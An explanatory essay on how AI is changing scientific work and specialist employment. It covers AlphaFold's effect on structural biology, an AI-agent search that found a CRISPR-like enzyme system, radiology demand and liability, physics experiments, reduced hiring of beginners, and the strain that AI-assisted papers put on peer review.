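A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply from DNA. But finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months to years and costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. A team has to copy the gene, get cells to make the protein and purify it. Then it usually either grows a crystal and fires X-rays at it, or freezes the protein in a thin film of ice and images it with an electron microscope. A US programme that tried to industrialise these steps between 2000 and 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

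Predicting a protein's shape by trying every possibility isn't feasible. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes per second, trying them all would take about 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 avoids this search. It learned from known structures and from comparisons of related proteins in different species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably close together in the folded protein. In a blind contest held every two years, the winning programs rarely scored above 40 out of 100 before 2018. DeepMind's first version scored nearly 60 that year, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges treated as being as accurate as an experiment. The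 company released the code and its first predictions in July 2021, and within a year had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold2 typically gives a protein's default shape. But many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug, a metal ion or another protein, and drug designers often need to know the bound shape. Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 try to predict these combinations. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of AlphaFold predictions with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions.

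### What structural biologists did next

AlphaFold's predictions do not appear to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that researchers added to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024, and found no decline in new experimental structures after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also went on publishing such structures at a similar rate. Researchers weren't just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the structures added near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

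Structural biologists used AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their experiments. X-ray measurements don't determine a structure by themselves, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. Before AlphaFold, they could do this for just under half of the X-ray structures that resembled nothing in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, because a prediction could serve as the starting point.

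This before-and-after count has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans supply one in the most recent study of this kind, from June 2026. They followed about 530,000 proteins and measured how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They then tested whether experiments increased more on well-predicted proteins than on badly predicted ones. These are their estimates for a protein that AlphaFold2 predicts well along its whole length:

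| Kind of experimental structure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of a protein already in the archive | +64% |
| New shapes of a known protein | +41% |
| Protein bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold unlike any seen before | −62% |

These figures are compatible with the flat total that Hill and Stein found, because the figures compare proteins with each other. If laboratories ran 100 projects, half of them on well-predicted proteins, moving eight or nine of the others to well-predicted proteins would open a gap of about 40% without adding a project. The fall in first structures has more than one cause. Mohnen and Gans found signs that researchers were already moving towards familiar proteins before AlphaFold2, as they ran out of easy new ones.

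The shift could slow the progress of later AI systems. Future models will learn from today's experiments, but a laboratory that solves the first structure in an unexplored family gets little reward for what it adds to their training data. Mohnen and Gans therefore expect laboratories to do too little of this work.

So far AlphaFold seems to have augmented experimenters. It took over the field's most famous task, and they moved to the questions it left open. However, both studies count structures, not jobs. Hill and Stein also warn that tenured scientists may keep doing the work they trained for even when it adds little. The computer scientists who used to help structural biologists may have lost more. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's effect on collaboration between them shrank from 2022 to 2024, and suggests that easier-to-use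 software had made the help less necessary.

Hill and Stein compared research outside structural biology on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with research on proteins that did. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second. They found no such increase in early drug research, perhaps because biologists must learn what a protein does in a disease before anyone tries to make a drug for it.

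### A search that took 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its AI agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as a strange pattern of repeats in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for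 people to review.

One agent found the new system during a side investigation, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. Before reporting it, the agent counted the copies, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier papers on it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that this is useful because ordinary programs sort sequences by features a biologist has chosen in advance, so they miss anything odd that isn't on the list. People can notice such things, but they can't read billions of sequences.

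Then the work slowed. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Almost a week after the announcement, Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts still didn't know what the system does. Its function remained unknown in early October. Finding out probably means making the enzyme, testing it on different molecules, and removing its gene from a virus to see what goes wrong. An AI system can suggest the order of these experiments, but someone still has to do them.

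Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This seems a little harsh, since CRISPR began as an unexplained pattern, but most such patterns don't lead to anything as useful.

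A team at the University of Copenhagen also says it made the discovery first. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

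The dispute affects who deserves credit and how much the agents did alone, but it matters less for what the case suggests about jobs. If Mestre is right about priority, the agents took less than a day to find something that specialists had also found, and neither group had published an explanation of what it does.

### What automated laboratories can do

Robots can do part of the slow work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a system in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the recipes and sent the results back to the model. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds, and the best one made the protein about 40% more cheaply than the previous best method. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols.

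That is about 6,000 recipes per round. The robots could run thousands of reactions side by side, so the model learned more from each round, although the reactions themselves were no faster. The approach suits small reactions with an easily measured result. The team tested only one protein, which glows when the recipe works, and automating an experiment on mice in the same way would be much harder.

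Better design can also reduce the amount of laboratory work. In a project Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude used existing scientific software to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs succeeded, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. That is a 27% success rate, compared with the 10% to 15% it calls typical. At 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, a laboratory would have needed to make and test about 2,800 designs to get as many successes. The comparison is rough because some targets are much easier than others.

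Analyzing the results is also fast. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude received a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt, and returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put one sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The physical work of making and measuring the molecules now takes up most of the time.

### Radiologists after Hinton's advice

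Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years.

Hospitals instead trained and hired more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 posts that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

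One reason is that radiologists spend only a minority of their time reading images. Mousa cites a study of radiologists at three hospitals, who spent about 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching. If software did all the reading instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many cases, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before.

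Demand for scans also grew. Radiologists could read much faster after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, and Mousa reports that scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Cheaper and quicker reading makes doctors more willing to order a scan, and an ageing population also needs more of them.

AI has also been less helpful to radiologists than its test scores suggest. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, the software alone was more accurate than most of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave the predictions too little weight. The results suggest that hospitals would do better to give some cases to the software and others to people, though the rules mostly prevent this.

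### Who answers for an unread scan

US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, but nearly all assist a doctor who remains responsible for the report. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital that replaced a radiologist with software would therefore save a salary but take on a risk it couldn't easily insure.

A company can accept that risk instead. In 2018 the same regulators cleared a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them, and its maker takes legal responsibility for its diagnoses. This works partly because the program checks for only one disease in one kind of image and rejects photographs too poor to judge.

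Chest X-rays are harder because they can show dozens of conditions. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. Its developers had designed it to sign off, without a radiologist, only the images it rated as almost certainly normal. It caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. But it cleared only 28% of the normal ones, so it would have removed 7.8% of all the X-rays from the radiologists' workload.

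The evidence is stronger in breast screening, because many European countries have two radiologists read every scan. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) ran AI alongside both radiologists for 55,581 women in Sweden. The AI alone would have detected 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. People still discussed suspicious cases before recalling anyone, so the software was not fully autonomous.

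In another Swedish trial, MASAI, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. This cut the number of readings by 44% in an analysis of about 80,000 women. The final results, published in 2026 and covering more than 105,000 women, showed that the new system was at least as safe as ordinary double reading. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group.

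The licensed reader kept the responsibility in that trial, but the number of readings still fell by nearly half. A licensing rule that requires one doctor per scan doesn't protect the second doctor's job. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a similar saving would require software to report some scans alone. Licensing therefore protects American radiologists more than European ones in this task, at least until the law changes. Radiologists are in short supply everywhere, so for now hospitals will probably use the saved hours to shorten queues.

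### Building and running a physics experiment

Experimental physicists have no licence to protect them, but they need much larger instruments than biologists do. The LIGO observatory, which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, has two sites, each with a laser beam split between two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the distance the light travels by about a thousandth of the width of a proton. Smidt lists earthquakes, air conditioners and lightning among the disturbances that can hide this change. Keeping the mirrors aligned is a large part of the work, and both sites have to record the same wave before it counts as a detection.

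AI helps steady the mirrors of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, and recognises likely signals within seconds so that astronomers can point their telescopes. Researchers at a Max Planck institute and Caltech also used AI to search possible detector layouts, and found dozens that should be more sensitive than the next generation of planned instruments. A theorist can use a new formula right away, but these detectors would have to be built before they could find anything, which would pose major cost and engineering problems.

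At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide up to 30 million times a second, and electronics must select almost immediately which collisions to keep. The first filter keeps about one in 4,000, and some of its AI models run in less than 50 billionths of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. Physicists have used neural networks in such experiments since the 1990s, and Smidt concludes that AI is "far from replacing physics expertise". This conclusion is fair for specialised tools that physicists build and test for one purpose, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can write the analysis software themselves.

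Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, has a similarly mixed view. She works on Mu2e, a Fermilab experiment that will look for a particle called a muon turning into an electron, which is extremely rare. The team has to choose the strength of the magnetic fields, the position of the target and many other settings. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she says this tuning can feel "more of an art than a science" and calls AI's help with it "a godsend". She has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, partly because developers trained them on other people's work without proper credit.

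Physicists seem to expect AI to help most with desk work. In autumn 2024, the Institute of Physics surveyed 700 people, mostly its members, and 97% saw at least some benefit for physics, mainly in data analysis, simulation and automating routine tasks. Respondents worried about losing understanding, but not about losing creativity. Robots for fusion reactors and particle accelerators were still at the exploratory stage.

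The survey predates agents that can do a day's calculation for $3, and those agents matter to experimenters too. No single physicist does every stage of a large experiment, so "experimental" covers very different jobs. A physicist who mostly writes analysis code for a big collaboration is nearly as exposed to AI as a theorist, while one who can find a leak in a vacuum system is much less exposed.

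## Hiring and training of early-career specialists

Beginners in most desk-based professions start with small, well-defined tasks, the kind AI agents now do best. A junior programmer fixes minor bugs, and a first-year doctoral student reworks a published calculation. If AI is displacing specialists, a drop in the hiring of beginners should be one of the first signs.

### Payrolls and job advertisements

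Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. Up to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. Employers mostly cut jobs rather than pay, and mostly in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of augmenting workers. Excluding technology companies changed the results little.

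Controlling for how well each employer was doing rules out some other explanations, such as companies shrinking after overhiring during the pandemic. It doesn't rule out a change that affected junior staff in these occupations at all employers, such as a shift of entry-level programming work abroad.

Agents can't explain much of this decline, because few people were using them yet. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of agents with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and classed a response as agentic if it ended with a request to use a tool. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

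Borri and colleagues wanted to know whether companies more exposed to agents hire less, but they had no record of which companies used them. They inferred exposure from share prices instead. For each listed US company, they fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data:

share return = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × market return + noise

A company has a high β if its shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use jumps. Borri and colleagues matched 1,784 companies to 34.8 million job advertisements and compared β with the number of advertisements in the following months. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over six months and 3.2% lower over nine.

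They also ran a sharper test around 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent. They fixed each company's β at its value just before the release. Until then, growth in advertisements had not differed significantly between companies with high and low exposure. In each month from October onwards, the more exposed companies advertised less, and over six months the gap was 4.7% per standard deviation of β. For an average company in the sample, which posted 334 advertisements a month, that is about 15 fewer.

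| Kind of advertisement | Growth over six months per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Non-senior posts | 4.5% lower |
| Posts asking for less than six years' experience | 4.9% lower |
| Posts that don't mention using AI tools | 5.2% lower |
| Senior posts | No significant difference |
| Posts asking for six or more years' experience | No significant difference |

These estimates come from separate regressions, so they need not average to the overall figure. Only about 11% of the advertisements are for senior titles, so "non-senior" includes many mid-career workers. The results are therefore better evidence that companies still want experienced staff than that graduates are hit hardest. Advertised wages did not fall, which fits the payroll finding that employers adjust the number of staff before they adjust pay.

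The weakest part of the design is β, the estimated response of a company's shares to a normal jump in agent use. If the shares move by about 5% in a typical week for unrelated reasons, 26 weeks of data give an estimate of β that is accurate only to within about one percentage point, while the average response for a whole industry is half a point or less. Noise like this usually hides a real effect rather than creating a false one, but β could also reflect other information that investors had. The 26 weeks before the release include the market turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025, and companies that tariffs hurt may have cut hiring later. However, the main results held for windows as short as 20 weeks, which would leave out April.

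Borri and colleagues offer some evidence that β measures what they intend. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. However, job advertisements don't directly measure employment, since a company whose staff stop resigning will advertise less without shrinking. The sample also covers only about 18% of US online advertisements and leaves out private companies, universities and government.

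### Why surveys find so little

In an international survey summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, 78% of firms used AI, but executives reported that it had almost no net effect on jobs over the previous three years. They thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three.

Both findings can be true. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3% of a workforce (an invented figure), losing 16% of them would reduce total employment by about 0.5%. An executive could easily overlook that, or make up for it by hiring elsewhere. More than 40% of the firms expected employment to rise or fall, so an average near zero may combine large gains and large losses.

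Surveys of workers have a different limitation. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed US adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created. Because the poll covered only employed people, it leaves out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another. It also can't measure how many graduates companies chose not to hire, and the payroll data suggest that most of the effect comes from reduced hiring of young people.

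### Freelance work

Freelance markets react faster than payrolls because clients who no longer need help can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got the work. Hourly rates became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

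That could have helped beginners, who have no ratings and charge less, but there are fewer entry-level projects to win. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Upwork has said that AI is reducing contracts of $500 or less. Newcomers used to build a record on these small jobs, such as translating an ordinary document.

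OpenAI and Upwork published a more optimistic study, *Work at the Frontier*, in November 2026. It describes demand as shifting, with clients combining skills in new ways and offering larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in finding new demand, since OpenAI sells tools that compete with these freelancers and Upwork earns money when clients post projects. The finding is still plausible, because Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026 while average income per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on them rose by about 65%. However, much of the new work seems to go to people who already have experience. Clients asked for experts in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects.

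### Who will take on a doctoral student

Science has no equivalent of the payroll data yet, but the incentives in theoretical physics are easy to see. Chandra and colleagues found that for less than $3, agents now do the sort of calculation students start with. The student's calculation used to make up for the time the supervisor spent on training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervising a project takes a professor 100 hours and saves 300 hours of calculation, for a net gain of 200 hours. If an agent can do the same calculation with only 10 hours of the professor's attention, choosing the student instead takes 90 more hours of the professor's time. A professor may still take the student, but now for the sake of teaching.

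Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the test, has stopped recruiting doctoral students for the time being, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). He told Kagan-Kans that astonishment, excitement and fear made him sleep badly for a couple of nights after he saw the results. One professor's pause doesn't establish a trend, and he may have stopped because he doesn't yet know what to teach, rather than because he thinks theorists have no future.

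Antoine Tilloy, a theoretical physicist, writes in *The short age of dragon riders* (2026) that since about August public AI models have been stronger than most theorists, himself included, at most technical tasks. He includes among these most of what doctoral students used to do every day. He has decided to use the models as much as he can, and says that clinging to the old craft will soon look unprofessional, "like bringing a coloring book to work". Tilloy reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin plans to study AI's proofs so that he can understand them and pass them on, while continuing his own research without AI.

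Tilloy finds that attitude self-serving, because he thinks research exists for its results. But he makes an exception for people who have not finished their doctorates, which concedes that a doctoral student's calculation is valuable mainly as training. Postdoctoral researchers are in a worse position, since their employers do want the answers, and their contracts usually last only two or three years.

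### Learning with an AI that gives the answer

Theorists commonly say that long calculations teach judgement. A student who has done many of them knows roughly how large an answer should be, which terms usually matter and when a method is about to fail. This knowledge also lets a person catch an agent's mistakes, such as the wrong formulas for the black string in Raju's test.

Experiments on other kinds of learner suggest that AI can harm learning, depending on how people use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with or without AI. Students using an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Students using a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam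 as those who had practised without AI.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial for Anthropic on 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. The group with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the group without one averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest difference was in debugging, the skill people need most if their job becomes checking a machine's code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations scored much higher than those who had it write the program.

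AI can also teach well. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class among 194 introductory physics students at Harvard. Students learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more from the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time.

So people learned less when AI did the step for them, and as much or more when it made them do the step themselves. An agent that returns a finished calculation is much more like the chat version that lowered the Turkish students' marks. A supervisor could tell students to attempt the work first and then have the agent mark it, which is roughly how young chess players train with engines that no human can beat. Chess players have a strong reason to keep to this because they must compete without the engine, but a student competing for a postdoctoral post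 against people who let agents do everything has a strong reason to let the agent do the work too.

Participants in all three trials studied established material, and no trial lasted longer than a term. None measured whether people learn to choose good research problems, so the trials can't show whether a theorist needs years of calculation to develop that skill.

### Starting on deeper questions

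The optimistic view is that students can skip the drudgery and begin with the interesting part. Tilloy points out that physicists stopped computing integrals and square roots by hand without losing the ability to do physics, and argues that they should now "move up in abstraction". The analogy only partly holds, because somebody still has to check an agent's work, which isn't necessary with a calculator's square root. It will become stronger if agents become as dependable as calculators.

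How much students would lose also varies between fields. Daniel Harlow, who works on black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, says that most of his effort goes into working out what to do, and that he may have finished 95% of a project by the time he can calculate anything. 返朴's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), which quotes him, suggests that effortless calculation could bring physicists back to thought experiments and larger collaborations. A student in Harlow's field might then spend five years on the more important work of deciding what to do. But beginners could traditionally contribute to the remaining 5%, and without it they would have nothing to offer until they learned to do the rest.

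If the optimists are wrong, the damage from training fewer specialists will take years to appear. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior experts, 40 of whom retire each year, and that training a replacement takes ten years. If the field halves its intake today, the number of experts stays the same for a decade because the students already in training keep arriving. After that it loses a net 20 experts a year, and by year 20 it has 800. Restoring the intake then would not help for another ten years.

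The right policy therefore depends on whether AI acquires research judgement within about a decade. If it does, a field that kept its full intake will have trained some people for work that machines do better. If it doesn't, a field that cut its intake will be short of the experts everyone else depends on. A company or department can avoid that shortage by hiring experts whom others have trained, so individual employers left to decide for themselves will probably hire too few beginners.

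### More papers than people can review

The young scientists who remain must compete in a rapidly growing literature. From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30% more papers in the high-energy theory section of arXiv, the site where they share work before publication, than in the same months of 2025. In the previous two decades, that section had never grown by more than 8% a year, according to 返朴, which reproduces a chart by Understanding AI. AI agents are the obvious cause, although the count doesn't show how many papers they helped write. On Zenodo, an open repository, one German physicist counted a more than 300-fold increase in papers on unified field theories within two years.

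Reviewers feel this more than the raw growth suggests, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If each author has p papers a year with k authors each, every submission needs r reviewers, and journals accept a share s of submissions, then

reviews each author owes per year = p × r / (k × s)

Suppose each researcher publishes three papers a year, each paper has three authors and two reviewers, and half of submissions are accepted. Each researcher then has to write four reviews a year to do their share. If the number of published papers rises by 30%, their share rises to 5.2 reviews. If many of the extra submissions are also weak and the acceptance rate falls to 30%, it rises to 8.7.

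AI can help review papers, especially by repeating calculations. But 返朴 notes that a model asked to find faults in a paper will always find some, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. Long machine-written arguments are harder to review. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory exists, and it asked a committee led by a Nobel laureate to assess the result. The committee confirmed that the proof passed Lean's check, but said that it had used AI to digest the code and did not fully understand the proof.

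Publication counts become a worse guide for hiring in these conditions. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of that gap must reflect who chose to use AI, since ambitious people in well-funded groups are more likely to adopt new tools. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning rather than agents. The researchers also found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics across science, as people moved towards questions with plenty of data.

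Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied the use of language models in about 2.1 million preprints. Researchers who adopted the models then produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on the field and the author's background. Elaborate prose used to accompany better work, but it no longer did in manuscripts written with these models. Similarly, on Upwork, a polished profile became less useful for predicting who got hired. A committee that can't trust the number or style of a candidate's papers will probably rely more on interviews and on letters from people it knows. Interviews are reasonably fair, but relying on letters favours students whose supervisors are already famous.

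### Who can afford the harder problems

The work in Raju's test costs $3 a calculation, which almost any department can afford. This may help students far from the main centres most, because those with no specialist nearby can now ask a model that can draw on the literature.

Costs rise steeply with difficulty, however. A group with $10,000 a year for computing could pay for more than 3,000 problems like Raju's, or for five to ten runs of the nine-loop calculation. The Navier–Stokes search, at roughly $6.5 million, would take the group's whole budget for 650 years. If young theorists come to need problems in the upper part of this range to make their reputations, students from a poor department could be well trained and still unable to compete.

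Connections to AI companies also matter. On 25 November a young Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI posted a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, after using about 400 million tokens over several months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists soon objected that the paper assumes some of the hardest steps or leaves them for later. Whether or not the proposal holds up, few doctoral students could have attempted it. Tilloy adds that the companies' internal models are a generation ahead of the public ones. Funding agencies could allocate computing time as they do telescope time, but they can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released.
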